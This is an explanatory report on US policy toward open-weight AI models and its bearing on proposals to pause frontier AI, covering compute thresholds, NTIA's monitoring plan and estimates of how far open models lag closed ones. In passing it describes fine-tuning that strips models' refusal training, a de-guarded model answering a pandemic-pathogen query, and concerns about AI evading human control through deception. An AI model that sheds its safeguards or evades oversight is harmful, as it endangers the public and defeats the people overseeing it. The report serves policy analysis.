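# US government positions on open-weight AI models and what they mean for a pause on frontier AI

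## Open weights, the idea of a pause, and the 2023 executive order

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only through a hosted service. President Joe Biden ordered a study of open-weight models in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that carried out the study, advised the government in 2024 to monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. President Donald Trump's administration endorsed open models in its 2025 AI Action Plan. In 2026 it held back some closed models but reportedly exempted American open ones from its review.

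A separate debate is whether to pause frontier AI by halting the training of models more capable than today's, for a time or until certain conditions are met. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability at a given time. Critics often cite open weights as a reason a pause could not work. Judging that claim requires distinguishing the release of weights, which most of the government's documents address, from the training of new models, which most pause proposals address.

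### What publishing the weights changes

Biden's order defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine how the model responds to an input. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone with the full set and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model. A company with a closed model sends users only its answers, so as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights, the company can refuse a request, keep a log, bar a customer or withdraw the model altogether.

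Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device, but anyone who downloads one can modify it. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to medical notes or to a minority language. It can also remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that the answer would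 have worked in a laboratory.

Developers cannot see how a downloaded model is used, because no requests pass through their servers, and they cannot take the release back. In an industry letter supporting open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories concede that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

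How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open models are Chinese.

### Training, release and hosted access

The best-known call for a pause is the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than the best of that time. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, revived the idea, writing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes this passage and criticises it. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement,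 in which AI systems build their own more capable successors and people lose control of the process.

Muhammad Amir doubts that a pause is politically possible, but he fairly describes the serious version in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026). In that version, agreed risk thresholds would trigger a conditional slowdown at the frontier, and the few actors able to build such systems would have to verify it. A blunter proposal in Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Anyone who evades the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

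A government that wants to restrain AI can act on training, on release or on hosted access, and the tools differ.

A limit on training applies before the model exists. To enforce one, officials must be able to detect large training runs and have the authority to stop them, whatever the developer plans to do with the weights.

A limit on release applies to a finished model. The developer may use the model internally and sell access to it, but may not post the weights, or may post them only after the model passes certain tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes such a limit, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The limit has to be in place before the weights are posted. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at other chokepoints.

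Officials can at any time impose or lift limits on who may use a model hosted on its developer's servers. Amir gives the example of June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models and the company complied by disabling them for everyone. No agency could disable a model that is already on thousands of private machines.

Restricting open weights and pausing frontier AI are separate policies. A country could forbid the release of weights while its companies trained ever larger closed models, or it could halt training and leave every existing open model in place. The two causes also had separate open letters in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind the Microsoft-organised letter in favour of open weights. In the other, thousands of AI company employees asked Washington to support international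 work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

### Whether open weights defeat a pause

One argument against a pause is that capable open-weight models are already on private machines around the world, out of any regulator's reach, and that the best of them trail the closed frontier by only months. On this view, a pause would stop only the companies that obey it, while attackers could still use the dangerous capabilities already in circulation and rivals could build on them. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that advocates of a pause are "already too late" because Chinese hackers have used a hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related but more careful argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI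 Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They write that because open models are so close behind, restrictions can keep a capability out of general circulation for a few months at most, and that governments would do better to spend on resilience, such as finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids. They are arguing against nonproliferation, the attempt to stop existing capabilities from spreading, rather than against a pause as such.

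The basic reply is that publishing a model's weights does not produce a stronger model. People can use the published model to write code and answer questions, but building its successor takes a new training run and an enormous amount of compute (the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in operations). The blogger danielms, who discloses that he works for a company serving open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that stopping frontier development "does not require banning open weight models". He thinks current open models are too weak to improve themselves and that smaller laboratories lack the compute to use them that way. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) says that people who hold the weights of a model "can use it but not improve upon it". That is slightly too strong, since fine-tuning does make a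 model better at particular jobs, but it falls far short of producing a new frontier model.

The reply seems right but limited in scope. The attack on Taiwan involved a model that already existed, and a halt to training would not have removed it. The case is strong evidence against the claim that a pause would protect people from today's hackers, but it does little to weaken Anthropic's worry about models nobody has trained yet.

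The objection still has some force, because open models trail a moving frontier by only a few months. If the closed laboratories stopped and the developers of open models carried on, the open models would catch up in perhaps half a year and then pull ahead. But their continued training would break the pause even if those developers kept their weights secret. Since most of the strongest open models come from China, the question becomes whether the United States and China would both stop. The Internet Governance Project argues that they would not, because neither would trust the other or welcome inspection of its advanced hardware and software, reasons that apply whether or not weights are open.

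The reply also rests on two facts that could change: the cost of training and the gap between open and closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could upset any regime built on restriction. Hedlin sees the gap between open and closed models narrowing, Astral Codex Ten has it steady at about six months, and danielms thinks it is probably widening. They may disagree partly because they are comparing different models, since danielms is referring to those that leading laboratories use internally and have not released.

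### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It covers many topics, from immigration to watermarks, and calls the systems that most worried the administration "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that are trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and apply across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that they do.

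The order included three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two examples describe what a person could do with a model, while the third describes a danger from the model itself. Limiting release does not obviously help with that danger, which could arise inside the developer's own offices. In 2026, Anthropic cited a similar danger as its reason for wanting the option of a pause.

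A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to show the dangerous capability, and technical safeguards from the developer don't exempt it. Both provisions make sense for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

**Section 4.2** contained the order's firmest duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to report on:

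- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, covering among other things help with biological weapons and the possibility of self-replication.

Commerce was to set the technical thresholds. Until it did, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as genomes. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster, with its location and total computing power. The interim threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, which no real cluster sustains, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and the biological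 threshold in under seventeen minutes. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

These rules only required companies to report information. No company had to ask permission before training or wait for an answer after reporting, and developers could still publish their weights.

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with open weights, under the heading "Soliciting Input on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights". It begins by stating that making weights widely available, for instance by posting them online, can greatly benefit innovation but also carries "substantial security risks". The only risk it names at that point is the removal of safeguards within the model. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report. The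 Secretary was to act through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, who heads the NTIA, and to consult the Secretary of State.

The consultation had to take in companies, academics, civil society and others, and to cover these matters:

- the risks from people fine-tuning such models or removing their safeguards;
- the benefits to innovation and research, including research on AI safety;
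- voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage the risks and preserve the benefits.

The report to the President was to set out benefits, risks and implications, and to recommend policy and regulation. Biden had not committed himself to any answer. Nothing in Section 4.6 restricted releases during the study. Its questions were all about models whose weights are widely available, and none covered whether anyone should train a more capable model. The order comes nearest to that subject in Section 4.4, where Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security only for recommendations on overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction.

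The order provided only one of the things a pause would need, a way for the government to learn about large training runs. Nobody can enforce a halt to these runs without knowing where they are, and Section 4.2 would have given the government advance notice of many of them. The compute threshold also applied equally to open and closed developers, as a limit on training would have to. But the order created no power to stop a run or block a release, and in practice it could not reach a Chinese laboratory training on its own hardware in China.

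Even the reporting requirement did not last long. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making it a standing regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers using more than 10^26 operations would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day with *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He formally notified Congress in March, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation ended the instruction behind the reporting duty less than fifteen months after Biden had given it. The study of open weights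 was already complete, because the NTIA had published its report in July 2024.

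## The 2024 NTIA report: monitor now, keep the option to restrict

In February 2024, the NTIA requested public comment to begin the study that Section 4.6 required. It received 332 comments, held two public events and published its findings on 30 July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order. The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised the government not to restrict open weights yet and described how officials could tell if that advice had become outdated.

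### Marginal risk

The agency wanted to know how much danger open models add to what would exist without them. It called this marginal risk, and counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class.
- The risk is greater than that from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than ten billion parameters.
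- The risk comes from models that developers will release in future, over and above the weights already in circulation.

The third condition follows from the fact that nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction can only affect future models. Under this condition, each capable release raises the baseline, and the next model of similar strength adds little marginal risk even if both are dangerous. The NTIA recognized part of this problem and wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another, but it offered no rule for handling a baseline that keeps rising.

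The evidence in 2024 was thin by this test. The agency found that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought the added risk from cyberattacks was unclear. The best-documented harm was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented. People were already making it with open models, but most of those models were too small for the study to cover. Researchers could also test only models that already existed, so they might find proof that a model's weights should have stayed private after the weights had been released.

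### Three options

The government could restrict the weights of certain models by banning publication, controlling exports, licensing the firms that receive the weights, or making developers widen access in stages while they watch for harm. Such measures might keep a dangerous capability from amateurs and rival states. But the NTIA argued that outside researchers would lose access they need for safety work, money and talent might move to more permissive countries, and a badly drawn rule would miss small models that already do harm. Some commenters added that the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights, as some courts have found it does for open-source software.

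The government could instead take no action on open-weight models, or promote them through subsidies and procurement. The NTIA thought this would leave officials less able to understand new risks and might make those risks worse.

The NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models and build the capacity to respond. This would cost the government money and burden companies, and compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets. But the agency found the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. A ban would also have prevented much of the research needed to decide whether restrictions were warranted.

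Waiting for evidence is a reasonable default when a mistake can be corrected. Officials can lift an unnecessary restriction, but they cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The NTIA's plan therefore depends on getting a warning before dangerous weights are public.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The NTIA planned to get early warning of risks from open models mainly by monitoring closed ones, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. It wanted audits of the leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers published the weights. For each risk, officials would maintain one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

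In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also need better definitions than those in the order. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B has too few parameters to count as a dual-use foundation model, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which does count, on several benchmarks.

If an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could restrict access to the model. It could instead act further downstream, such as by controlling physical materials or improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

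In an appendix, the NTIA applied the method to the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to the training of an average adult. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. Each indicator has four levels, and together they form a grid of 16 cells, each listing possible responses.

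Suppose tests show that someone with a specialised master's degree could now succeed, using materials from specialist suppliers that the law does not restrict. The cell for that combination lists two options: restrict certain classes of models or restrict the materials. If the suppliers were already heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. But if a bachelor's degree or a serious hobby were enough, restricting the models would be the only response listed, even if the suppliers were heavily regulated.

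Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 cells. This option covers access to closed models as well as open weights, but none of the cells includes a limit on training. The NTIA meant the grid to illustrate a way of deciding and left the actual thresholds to specialists.

### The policymaking runway

The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the period between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. During that period, the government can study the capability while only a few companies control it, and decide whether anyone should be allowed to publish weights with the same ability. Once weights are published, removing them from a hosting site does little to stop their spread, because people who have downloaded them can share them directly. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing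 system that no single party controls.

Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with leading closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the lag was shrinking. By its count, an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but only eight to ten months to rival GPT-3.5.

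Later evaluators have mostly found shorter lags. They usually take a leading open model and find when the best closed models were at the same level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method for its July 2026 estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released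 between January and September 2025. It considered the network tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates AI models with a method used in school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI (2026) used this method to compare Chinese models with the American frontier and found the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the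 odds of success. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not statistically significantly better. By this measure, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model.

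More recently, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap using a version of Epoch's index for cyber capabilities, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated it by counting the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Evaluator | Date | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
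|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | General | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General and cyber | About 6 months in general, 4 on cyber |
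| Barry and Lee | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo | General | 93 days and 177 days |

These figures do not show a clear trend, and much of the difference between them comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI included private tests, so developers could not tune their models to them. On its private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one public mathematics benchmark, the scores were 97% and 100%. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public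 ones.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, shows how far a public ranking can mislead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered its release in July, when it beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never produced an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

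Even the longest of these lags is short for policymaking. The NTIA study took nine months from the order to publication. A government that starts its study when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability will probably finish after an open model has the same ability.

### How much time a one-sided halt would buy

The NTIA did not consider what would happen if only closed developers paused, but the same measurements allow a rough estimate. Suppose every closed American developer stopped training more capable models on 1 January 2027, while open developers continued at their present pace. On AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, open models would catch up between the beginning of May and the beginning of August, at least in cyber capabilities. After that, open models would be the most capable.

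Extending the halt would not lengthen the delay. Let F(t) be the frontier's capability at time t if nobody stops, and let L be the number of months by which open models trail the frontier, so that their capability is F(t − L). If closed developers halt at time 0, the best model in the world stays at F(0) until open models catch up at t = L. Capability then follows its original path, L months late. Two years into the halt, the world would be only four to seven months behind where it would otherwise have been.

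The calculation starts from released models. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their best, so open developers might need longer to match what the halted companies hold internally. The calculation also assumes that open developers would keep up their pace with no one ahead of them. The measurements don't test this, because evaluators took all of them while the frontier was moving. Followers learn from leaders which methods work, and some may train on the leaders' outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Chinese developers also have less compute. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April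 2026. Kimi K3 had not reproduced them by July.

But a halt could also speed up the followers. Customers, investors and engineers might leave the halted companies for those still training, much as the NTIA feared they would leave a country that restricted weights.

The lag is therefore more useful for estimating how soon open models would catch up than how fast they would advance afterward. Their developers would catch up by copying existing models, which they could still query if the halted companies kept selling access. To go further, they would have to make the discoveries themselves and pay for larger training runs. The delay could then grow well beyond seven months, though nobody has measured how fast these developers advance without frontier models to copy.

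### What the report implies for a pause

The NTIA's main argument against restriction is also the one most useful to critics of a pause. The NTIA wrote that if other countries that can build such models do not restrict their weights, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". It added that restrictions depend significantly on international agreement about their scope.

This argument against limits on release has become stronger since 2024. The agency wrote then that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built elsewhere. An American rule would therefore have withheld models that others could not easily replace. By July 2026, CAISI had judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A rule that bound only American developers would have left it available to everyone.

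The argument also applies to a halt in training, but with less force. American closed models still lead, so stopping their development would hold back the frontier immediately, although how long the effect lasted would depend on the countries that refused to join. A breach would also be easier to repair, because a country that discovers a forbidden training run may still be able to stop it before it produces a model, whereas a single developer can permanently defeat a limit on release by posting its weights. Both policies need other countries to take part in order to last. The NTIA concluded that Washington should prioritize international cooperation on open weights.

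Supporters of a pause can point to the range of restrictions the NTIA kept as options: licensing before release, a rule that only hosted versions may reach the public, and a complete ban on public distribution, including hosted access. The agency thought existing export law might authorize such restrictions, or that Congress could, but it did not examine the legal question in detail. It also said they "should require significant evidence of risk". Even under the strictest of them, a company could still train a more capable model for its own use.

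The NTIA's plan relies on developers training closed models, because its early warning comes from seeing dangerous abilities in those models first. This makes sense if the danger is that the wrong people will get the model. But pause advocates who fear the model itself want to act before anyone builds it, so a warning from a finished closed model comes too late for them.

The NTIA hardly discussed the risk that models might evade human control. The order's definition includes such models, but in endnote 7 the agency called this an "as-yet speculative risk" and said it could not yet discuss it meaningfully in greater depth, because AI agents could not independently carry out complex or open-ended tasks. It did note that people with the weights could give a model more permissions than its developer intended. The first condition of the marginal-risk test would have excluded much of the subject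 anyway, because it does not count risks that arise equally from open and closed models.

The NTIA's stated reason for setting aside loss of control, that agents cannot manage long tasks, no longer holds. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step network attack without human help in one attempt out of ten. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders, and the evaluators had told the model to attack it, so the result is not evidence that a model would escape control on its own. But because the NTIA's reason is out of date, its silence on loss of control counts neither for nor against a pause meant to prevent it.

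### How much of the monitoring exists

The government has built the part of the monitoring system that measures how far open models lag behind closed ones. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, before the three evaluations of 2026. These evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, but the two comparisons are nearly equivalent as long as the best open models are Chinese.

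Thresholds that would trigger a government response are harder to find. CAISI's 2026 assessments contain scores, comparisons and tests of safeguards, but no such thresholds. The tests also do not always come before release. CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

The evaluators were earlier with Kimi K3, publishing their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot then released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

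## The 2025 Action Plan: open models as a national asset

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried an export control on model weights, one of the restrictions the NTIA had only listed as possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced what became known as the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule required companies to get authorization before sending the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations to a broad set of countries. Firms based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception, but not to send weights to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

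The rule did not apply to published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold. Each strong open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. This follows the NTIA's reasoning about marginal risk, that restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. A developer could have escaped the control by publishing its weights, though few companies would release their best model's weights just to avoid a licence.

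The rule's other half covered chips, and it came closer to what a pause would need. BIS set a quota of advanced chips for many countries. It also let approved data-centre operators build around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Washington would have known where much of the world's frontier training could take place, but the rule did not limit the training itself.

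Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order, so that the agencies could suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order does not mention open weights or the training of frontier models.

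The diffusion rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was dropping the rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. BIS promised a replacement and, on the same day, warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

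### What the plan offers open models

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, gives four reasons for supporting open models in a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government bodies that cannot send sensitive data to an outside vendor can run them on their own machines. Academic researchers often need the weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Finally, open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so America needs leading open models "founded on American values".

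The section leaves the decision to publish with the company. Whether and how to release a model, the White House wrote, is "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government should create a supportive environment. It recommended five actions:

- improve the financial market for compute, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies;
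- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme for sharing such resources;
- turn that pilot into a lasting operation that can serve more researchers and educators;
- publish a new national strategy for AI research and development;
- have the NTIA bring companies and other interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

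These modest measures lower the cost of building and studying models and aim to raise demand for open ones. None of them pays companies to publish weights or calls for testing models before publication, and the section mentions no risks.

A year earlier, the NTIA had weighed three options for open-weight models and advised the government to monitor them. The White House instead chose promotion, another of the three, and gave the NTIA the job of finding customers for the models. The plan kept some monitoring in a separate section on national security, but it dropped the step in which a bad enough test result could lead the government to restrict the release of weights.

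The government has since carried out parts of the plan. CAISI has tested several Chinese models, as the White House asked, and Commerce has tightened its chip controls. In 2026 the government also reportedly exempted American open models from its review of frontier models. But *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found that the National Security Science and Technology Strategy of August 2026 names 15 critical technology areas and 12 subfields of AI and autonomy, yet never mentions open weights or open-source software development in its 24 pages. The White House science office wrote that its lists were not comprehensive, and it had yet to produce a separate AI plan at the time. The strategy is also largely about military technology. The omission is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy, but it suggests that the "geostrategic" case for open models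 had little influence when officials ranked technologies for national security.

### The race argument

The plan's case against restraint starts in its first sentence, which says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In their introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio compare the contest to the space race and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In the plan's view, private companies will win the race if the government lets them innovate quickly, so regulation is an obstacle. The White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, to review past consumer-protection cases against AI companies, and to consider withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome laws.

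The plan also quotes Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he said onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Fortune (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this way of thinking to the Biden years, when officials came to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. They concluded that the United States had to slow China down by restricting its supply of chips. The Biden and Trump administrations both accepted the race, but Biden's officials were more willing to regulate American companies.

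In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, The New York Times, 2025). Vance said he did not know, but that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped Pope Leo XIV would.

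Vance's answer is less hostile to a pause than the plan is. He did not call the danger imaginary, and he said he had read the paper by an earlier guest of Douthat's who predicted disaster from AI. He objected to the United States stopping alone. Supporters of an international halt mostly agree with him on this, and propose that the United States and China stop together. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and that the United States, China and other countries should band together to prevent it. Under such an agreement, each government would halt on condition that it could check the other's data centres, so neither would have to rely on trust.

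Whether this answers Vance depends on what each government wants. If each would rather both countries stop than both continue, and would keep to a halt as long as the other did, the only obstacle is the fear of being cheated, which good verification could remove. But if either government would rather continue while the other stops, verification won't help, because that government wouldn't want to join a halt. The race argument leads toward the second case, since a government that expects lasting dominance from winning has reason to continue even if its rival stops. Soares's view leads toward the first, because he thinks a country that built superintelligence would die with everyone else.

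By September 2026 the administration sounded closer to the second case. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development, with independent oversight, industry-wide regulation and a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Trump dismissed the idea the next day and said he wanted America to keep its lead, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). Vance found it odd that leading companies were begging for regulation and compared their request to a "Trojan horse", Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. Yet the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted in the same week that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Trump could still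 negotiate a slowdown after rejecting one in public, though his stated aim of winning leaves him little to offer.

### Testing and chip controls in the same plan

Although the plan is hostile to regulation, it gives the government several jobs that a pause would also require. The White House asked CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that because America leads, the dangers in its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The NTIA's policymaking runway rests on the same reasoning, but officials would use the time differently. The NTIA wanted to be able to restrict a release, while the White House spoke of understanding the risks to defend the country.

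The plan also has intelligence agencies and others collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and it is strict about hardware. The White House called for:

- exploring features in advanced chips that verify their location, so that officials can tell whether they are in a country of concern;
- closer monitoring of countries where smugglers may divert chips;
- new export controls on the components of chip-making machines, because existing rules mostly cover whole systems;
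- pressure on allies to adopt the same controls, with tariffs if necessary.

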